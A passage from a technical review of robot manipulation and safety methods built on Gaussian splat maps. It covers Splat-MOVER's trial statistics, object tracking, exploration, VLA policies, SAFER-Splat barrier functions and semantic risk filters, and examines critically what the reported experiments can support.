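A grasp counted as a trial only if MoveIt found a path for it, so proposing unreachable grasps would not lower a system's success rate in the table. The rates measure how often a grasp worked once MoveIt had found a path, and the share of commands that the robot could carry out may be lower.

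Across the four objects, Splat-MOVER grasped successfully in 74 of 80 trials, F3RM* in 47 and LERF-TOGO in 40. LERF-TOGO did best on the drill, with 20 successes out of 20 against 19 for Splat-MOVER, but it scored zero for grasp location because it always held the drill by the top, outside the region the team had chosen. Holding a drill by the top is fine for moving it to a mat but not for drilling a hole, and no task required the robot to use a tool.

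The region measure is also uneven across objects, covering only the handle of the saucepan but the whole knife and guard. The knife's region rate equals its grasp rate for all three systems, so it adds no information about where they held the knife.

Splat-MOVER lifted the saucepan in all 20 trials but held it by the handle in only 12. It also placed the pan on the burner 12 times. These totals don't show whether bad grips caused the failed placements. Shorinwa and colleagues suggest instead that placements failed because the burner leaves little room for error.

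The drill had the highest share of grasps in the right region, although its scene had the lowest SSIM between the map and VRB. So in this small set of scenes, SSIM was a poor predictor of how well the robot would grip.

F3RM* placed the knife more reliably than Splat-MOVER did, succeeding after 11 of 12 pickups against 14 of 17. But it picked up the knife less often, so it placed it in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 14 for Splat-MOVER. With the other three objects, F3RM* succeeded after only 2 of 35 pickups. This contrast suggests that something other than the grip went wrong, perhaps how this version chose or reached its destinations.

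### Completing both stages

Shorinwa and colleagues report whole-task success rates of 40% for Cooking, 65% for Chopping, 70% for Cleaning and 80% for Workshop. The first three match the table if the second-stage pick rate is a share of all 20 trials, including those that had already failed. In Cooking, for example, 50% of 20 trials is 10 picks, and 80% of those is 8 completed tasks, or 40%. The same calculation gives 75% for Workshop, which is one trial fewer than the reported 80%.

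If the team had tested the two stages separately, and success in one did not affect the other, multiplying the four rates would give about 24%, 46%, 53% and 68%. The counts fit the cumulative reading better. In every task, the number of second-stage picks is slightly below the number of first-stage placements, as it should be if failed trials drop out along the way:

| Trials still successful, out of 20 | First pick | First place | Second pick | Second place |
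|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Chopping | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Cleaning | 18 | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Workshop | 19 | 18 | 17 | 15 |

The second pick was much more reliable than it appears in the first table if we count only the trials that reached it. In Cooking, the robot picked up the fruit in 10 of those 12 trials. Across all four tasks, it completed 50 of 80 trials. Of the 30 failures, 15 occurred when it put down the first object, including eight at the burner.

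This is reasonable evidence that an edited map can support a second step when the first has gone to plan. It doesn't show how much the editing contributed, which would require testing the same robot with the unedited map. In Cooking, that robot would fairly clearly fail, since the old map shows the saucepan in the wrong place. A tougher test would compare the edited map with a new scan taken between the stages.

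### How much 20 trials can support

With so few trials, chance can account for sizeable differences. The Wilson interval is a common way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit a result. For an observed rate p̂ in n trials, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

Splat-MOVER grasped the cleaning spray in 18 of 20 trials (Wilson interval 70% to 97%), and F3RM* grasped it in 15 of 20 (53% to 89%). Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives an interval for the difference that runs from 9 points in favour of F3RM* to 38 points in favour of Splat-MOVER. The trials therefore don't establish that Splat-MOVER is better at grasping the spray.

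The saucepan result is much stronger. Splat-MOVER's 20 successes give an interval of 84% to 100%, and LERF-TOGO's 8 give 22% to 61%. The whole Cooking task also succeeded 8 times out of 20, so it has the same wide interval.

More trials narrow the confidence interval. In *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark with 100 trials per task, a 90% success rate has an interval of 83% to 94%. Ou and colleagues ran 50 trials of a long task in which the robot fetched a banana from a drawer. Their system succeeded in 60% and the best competitor in 40%, but the intervals still overlap, at 46% to 72% and 28% to 54%. Researchers still use small samples for harder tasks. *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) reports 100 trials of ordinary pick-and-place but only 20 of fitting a bag into a bin. Its 5-point lead over the next system on the bag task is a difference of one trial.

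The Wilson formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If several trials used the same map, they shared its errors, and repeating them would reveal little about how well the system would work with a new scan or a different saucepan.

Independent tests of Splat-MOVER's success rates would help here, but researchers who built later systems with similar maps used other baselines. Jia and Xu compared theirs with ReKep, which turns instructions into constraints on points on the objects. Ou and colleagues compared theirs with PointVLA and DexVLA, two vision-language-action models.

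## When the map is out of date or the motion is unsafe

Splat-MOVER uses no camera while the arm moves, so its map can go out of date without warning. Its editor could take an object's motion from live sensors, but Yu, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Object Gaussian Splat (POGS) for Tracking Human and Robot Manipulation*, group it with systems that update the map from the gripper's known motion. Such updates work only while the object moves with the gripper, and Shorinwa and colleagues acknowledge that the editor does not model slippage.

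The following example is inferred from the design, not taken from the trials. If the saucepan slipped out of the gripper on the way to the burner, the arm would finish its motion, and the editor would put the pan's Gaussians on the burner while the real pan lay on the table. MoveIt takes its obstacles for the second stage from the edited map, so it would steer the arm around a pan that is not there and might steer it into the one on the table. The gripper would then drop the fruit onto a bare burner.

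### Tracking objects and mapping on the move

Shorinwa and colleagues propose tracking the objects during the task, and POGS, from Berkeley and the Toyota Research Institute, does this. A camera on the robot's wrist first photographs the scene from 35 viewpoints. The scan takes about two minutes, and fitting the map takes about three. The software groups the Gaussians into objects and gives each Gaussian 64 numbers, taken from the image model DINOv2, that summarise its appearance.

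During the task, a fixed stereo camera watches the table. For each new frame, the software renders the objects' features and depth from that camera's position and compares them with the live ones. Gradient descent then shifts and rotates each object's Gaussians until they match. The map therefore tracks the object whether a robot or a person moves it.

In one experiment, the robot repeatedly picked up one object and placed it on another until tracking failed, with a person rearranging the objects before every attempt. When the person turned a clothes iron by up to 90°, the robot made 12 placements in a row in its best run and averaged 7.2 over five runs. When the person could turn the iron to any angle, the average fell to 3. Placement errors averaged about 3 centimetres across the tasks, which could matter when placing something on a small burner.

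In a second experiment, which more closely resembles a slip, a person twisted a drill in the robot's grip, and the robot had to realign the drill's tip with a target. The robot recovered in 48 of 50 trials after twists of up to 15°, taking 6 seconds on average, and in 40 of 50 after twists of up to 30°, taking about 13 seconds.

A dropped saucepan would be harder to track. POGS updates five times a second, and a dropped object falls about 20 centimetres between updates. Yu and colleagues had to move objects slowly to keep track of them. Tracking also gets worse when the gripper hides part of the object, and the method assumes surfaces with little shine, which excludes many steel pans.

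Nagami, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, remove the separate scan. Their robot receives a request such as "find a person" in a place it has never mapped, and builds a semantic Gaussian map while it searches. To choose a path, it scores the views along it for coverage and relevance. The software divides space into small cubes and stores the directions from which the camera has already seen each one. If a new view would look at a cube along direction d, and the stored directions are d<sub>v</sub>, the coverage gain is

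$$g = \frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1 - \max_v\, d_v \cdot d\Bigr)$$

A repeat of an earlier view scores 0. If the closest earlier view differs by 60°, the gain is 0.25, and a cube that the camera has never seen always gets the highest value. Averaging over an image gives a coverage score G<sub>I</sub>, and averaging the match with the request gives a relevance score G<sub>S</sub>. For a path with K viewpoints x<sub>k</sub>, the total is

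$$G = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^{K-k}\bigl(c\,G_I(x_k) + G_S(x_k)\bigr)$$

where c sets the weight of coverage and the discount factor γ gives later viewpoints more weight.

Nagami and colleagues ran 36 trials on real robots, a drone and a four-legged Spot, covering several methods and settings. When the object was out of sight at the start, VISTA's success rate was six times that of the competing methods. When it was visible, the rates were about equal. The sixfold figure therefore rests on few trials, and the robots had to find objects, not handle them.

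Mapping while moving also doesn't guarantee a current map, because the coverage gain has no term for the age of a view. If the robot has seen the burner from every side and the pan then falls off, the burner still scores low for coverage, although the relevance score may bring the camera back to it.

### Letting a policy control the motion

The remaining remedy is to let a policy that receives camera images control the arm. Shorinwa and colleagues did not test Splat-MOVER against such policies in 2024, partly because of the differences in data and training. Splat-MOVER is also a way of representing a scene, with a standard planner attached, so the comparison would mostly have tested the planner.

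They reprinted OpenVLA's published results instead, which average 70.6% over 17 tasks, against 20.0% for Octo. Those tasks differ from Splat-MOVER's, so the figures are weak evidence about which approach is better. They suggested combining the two by keeping Splat-MOVER's stored map and adding a policy to correct the motion.

*VistaVLA* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines Gaussians with a policy in another way. The system comes from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and is unrelated to VISTA. At each control step, it builds a new set of semantic Gaussians from the current camera images instead of keeping a lasting map. It compresses roughly 100,000 Gaussians into 64 summary vectors and passes these to a VLA along with the instruction and an image from the wrist camera. The robot carries out four predicted actions and then repeats the process.

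Over seven real tasks with ten trials each, VistaVLA averaged a success rate 22.8 percentage points higher than the VLA it extends, or about 16 more successes in total. When Liu and colleagues changed the robot's working height, VistaVLA succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 6 for the original VLA. When they moved the objects to new positions, VistaVLA succeeded in 3 of 10 trials and every other policy failed all of them. A current 3D representation therefore helps, but live images alone do not make a policy robust to displaced objects. VistaVLA also needs calibrated cameras, and because it keeps no lasting map, it has no record of objects outside the cameras' view.

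Schwager's lab also uses splatting to train policies. *LEGS* (2026), unrelated to an earlier Berkeley mapping system of the same name, is a simulator made of Gaussian splats. According to the Multi-Robot Systems Lab, it generates synthetic data of humanoid robots walking and handling objects, so nobody has to steer a real robot to collect examples. VLAs fine-tuned on this data work on the real robot without further training. Such a policy doesn't depend on a stored map when it acts, though errors in the simulated scene could still affect what it learns.

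### SAFER-Splat: keeping clear of the Gaussians

A motion can be unsafe even when the map is up to date. *A Control Barrier Function for Safe Navigation with Online Gaussian Splatting Maps* (Chen, Swann and colleagues, 2024) presents SAFER-Splat, a safety filter for drones. It changes the pilot's or planner's commanded acceleration only as much as needed to keep the drone clear of the map's Gaussians.

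The filter treats the drone as a sphere with centre p and radius r, and each Gaussian as a solid ellipsoid. If y<sub>i</sub> is the point of ellipsoid i nearest to the drone and ε is a chosen buffer, then outside the ellipsoid

$$h_i(p) = \lVert p - y_i \rVert^2 - (r+\epsilon)^2$$

The drone is clear of that Gaussian as long as h<sub>i</sub> is not negative. With a radius of 15 centimetres and a buffer of 5 centimetres, h<sub>i</sub> is 0.21 at a distance of half a metre and zero at 20 centimetres.

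A drone can't stop instantly, so it has to slow down before h<sub>i</sub> reaches zero. The filter therefore requires, with positive constants α and β,

$$\ddot h_i + (\alpha+\beta)\,\dot h_i + \alpha\beta\, h_i \ge 0$$

The last term is large when the drone is far from an obstacle, so the drone may approach quickly. As h<sub>i</sub> shrinks, the drone has to slow its approach. The commanded acceleration enters through the first term, so the filter can look for an acceleration that satisfies this inequality for every Gaussian and is as close as possible to the pilot's command. Chen and colleagues prove that an acceleration satisfying all the inequalities always exists if the drone starts in the safe region, because braking at (α + β) times the current velocity satisfies them. The proof assumes that the drone accelerates exactly as commanded.

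In the hardware test, a pilot repeatedly tried to fly a 22-centimetre drone into obstacles in three indoor scenes. A desktop computer built a map of 150,000 to 300,000 Gaussians during the flight and corrected the pilot's commands 15 times a second. The team switched the filter on after 5 to 30 seconds of mapping. The drone hit nothing, though in two scenes it briefly entered the buffer by 1 to 4 millimetres, which the team attributed to the drone's low-level controller. The abstract's claim that a pilot "cannot invoke a collision" is stronger than this test of one pilot in three scenes can support.

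The proof concerns distances to the ellipsoids, so it is useful only to the extent that they match the room. An obstacle without Gaussians adds no inequality, so the method does not account for it. Chen and colleagues say that the method assumes a "relatively accurate" map and that this assumption may fail when objects move. They also measured safety in simulation against a Gaussian map, so those tests could not reveal errors in the map.

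The paper describes the 99% ellipsoid of each Gaussian as the map's minimal geometry, but the filter uses the one-standard-deviation ellipsoid, whose axes are about 3.4 times shorter. For a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, this moves the surface inwards by 2.4 centimetres. The buffer can make up for this, but the filter does not calculate it from the map's likely error, so an engineer has to choose it from experience.

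### Safe distances and unsafe tasks

A collision filter has no information about the purpose of a motion. If a search for "saucepan" returns a bowl, the arm can reach the bowl along a path that touches nothing else. The arm can also carry a full cup 20 centimetres above a laptop while every h<sub>i</sub> stays positive. Chen and colleagues leave this kind of safety to future work.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a person used a keyboard to steer a robot arm holding a cup of water near a laptop and some books. Without a filter, the arm broke at least one safety rule in 59% of time steps. A filter for collisions and joint limits reduced this to 42%, and the remaining violations were of semantic rules, such as not holding water above electronics. The team's own filter prevented all violations.

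That filter gets its rules from a language model, GPT-4o. For each object in the scene, the software queries the model on whether the held object may be above, under or around it, whether the arm should approach it with extra caution, and whether the held object may tilt. If water must not be above the laptop, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards past the robot's reach and treats the whole column as an obstacle. The same kind of barrier condition then keeps the gripper out. When the held object must not tilt, the filter penalises rotation but doesn't forbid it.

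The zero counts only violations of rules that the language model produced, so breaking a rule the model had left out would not have counted. Brunke and colleagues tested the model separately on more than 50 known constraints and got better precision and recall by asking it about one relationship at a time.

### Learning how far apart to keep things

Brunke and colleagues' spatial rules either forbid a region or allow it. Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*, a paper that Schwager co-wrote, use a graded value that depends on both the objects and the distance between them. They call it viability, and a higher viability means a lower risk. For a pair of objects φ at distance d, it is

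$$v(d,\phi) = P(\hat d < d \mid \text{safe}, \phi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \phi)$$

The first factor, the likelihood, is the share of safe handling that took place at distances below d. If people rarely bring a cup closer than 30 centimetres to a laptop, the likelihood is near zero at 10 centimetres. The second factor, the prior, measures how safe the pair is regardless of distance.

The likelihood comes from seven videos, each 30 seconds to 2 minutes long. In each, a person moves one object around another naturally and carefully. Software tracks both objects, records the distances between them, and trains a small network to predict the distribution from the objects' visual features. The videos yield 648,000 training examples, but from only seven pairs of objects.

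To build the prior, a language model listed 338 kinds of household object and rated about 60,000 pairs from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe), giving reasons such as spillage or fire. At run time, the software matches each part of the image to the nearest listed object and looks up the rating.

Bayes' rule would also divide the product by P(d̂ < d | φ), the overall probability that the two objects are that close, in safe and unsafe handling together. Estimating it would require unsafe examples, which Chen and colleagues deliberately avoid collecting. They instead assume that distance is independent of the kind of object, since a robot can move what it holds anywhere. The term is then the same for every pair at a given distance, so they drop it without changing which pair ranks as riskier. They concede that real kitchens break this assumption, since plates are often near knives, but attribute such patterns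 to the task. Even if the assumption holds, viability is a relative score, not the probability that a motion is safe.

One adjustment remains. A prior of zero would make the viability zero at any distance, so the prior P becomes

$$P' = 1 - e^{-\lambda d}(1 - P), \qquad \lambda = 0.5 \text{ per metre}$$

In an example with invented values, a cup of water and a laptop have a prior of 0.2, and the likelihood is 0.1 at 10 centimetres and 0.9 at 50 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, the adjusted prior is 0.24 and the viability is 0.024. At 50 centimetres, they are 0.38 and 0.34. In the robot experiments, the planner kept the held object far enough away for viability to reach 0.1, which in this example would happen between 10 and 50 centimetres.

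Chen and colleagues first tested whether the risk model ranks risks as people do. In a shelf scene and a kitchen scene, 17 people ranked five ways of moving a cup, and the model had to pick the least and most risky in each scene. The paper reports that the model agreed with people on all four choices, but its appendix suggests agreement on only three. The model chose the shelf with the stationery as safest, while the chatbot answers marked correct in the appendix imply that people chose the shelf with the notepad. The comparison with the chatbots was uneven because they received two frames of each video and the risk model received 20.

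The second test used a robot arm in 16 scenarios. Fourteen people rated each motion for riskiness, giving 224 ratings per method. The two learned policies, a diffusion policy and the VLA GR00T, had trained on about 30 careful demonstrations.

| Source of the motion | Safest rating | Safest two ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Risk field with a conventional planner | 134 | 196 |
| Person steering the arm | 62 | 191 |
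| Diffusion policy | 14 | 29 |
| GR00T | 13 | 31 |

The risk field clearly did better than the learned policies, and it got the safest rating more than twice as often as the person did. However, the raters judged only how risky a motion looked, so a planner that takes wide detours would do well on this measure. The experiment did not count spills or damage.

### When a label is wrong

All of these semantic methods depend on recognising the objects. If the software labels a laptop "tray", SAFER-Splat's guarantee still holds because it uses no labels, but SAFER-Splat never kept water away from the laptop anyway. Brunke and colleagues' filter would still stop the arm from hitting the laptop, because that constraint comes from the measured shape. But the column above the laptop that keeps water out would probably disappear, so the cup could pass overhead without breaking any remaining rule. Mislabelling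 the laptop "book" would have left it protected, because in their tests the language model also kept water away from books. The software always picks the closest name from a list, so even an unfamiliar object gets a label.

With the risk field, a wrong label would retrieve the wrong rating. The likelihood might reduce the error because it uses visual features rather than names, but it is based on only seven pairs. The method offers no formal guarantee in any case.

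Mollaei Khass, Cosse and Motee (2026), in *SemSafe-3DGS*, protect the geometric guarantee from such errors, at a price. Their filter, for mobile robots, multiplies the clearance from each Gaussian by a positive weight that depends on its label:

$$\rho_i = \kappa_i\,(D_i - r)$$

Here r is the robot's radius and D<sub>i</sub> is a cautious estimate of distance, averaged over the worst part of its uncertainty range. Hazardous objects get a small weight κ<sub>i</sub>. With a weight of 0.2, a clearance of 50 centimetres counts as 10 centimetres, so the robot reacts earlier. A positive weight can't make a negative clearance positive, so a wrong label can't make a collision count as safe. For the same reason, the weight can't forbid a place that is free of obstacles, such as the space above a laptop. The formula that combines all the Gaussians adds some margin, but that margin wasn't designed to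 prevent spills.

Across four simulated scenes, the filter kept the robot safe in about 99% of runs, close to SAFER-Splat's 99.5%, and took under 3 milliseconds per step, compared with 81 for SAFER-Splat. Mollaei Khass and colleagues also showed that the weights change the robot's path near hazardous objects, but they took the labels from the dataset's annotations, so the experiment did not test recognition errors.

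Mislabeling the held object could do more harm than mislabeling the laptop. Brunke and colleagues' filter lets the robot tilt a dry sponge and carry it over electronics. If the robot searched for a sponge but picked up a cup of water, and the software kept the label "sponge", the filter would apply the sponge's rules to the cup.
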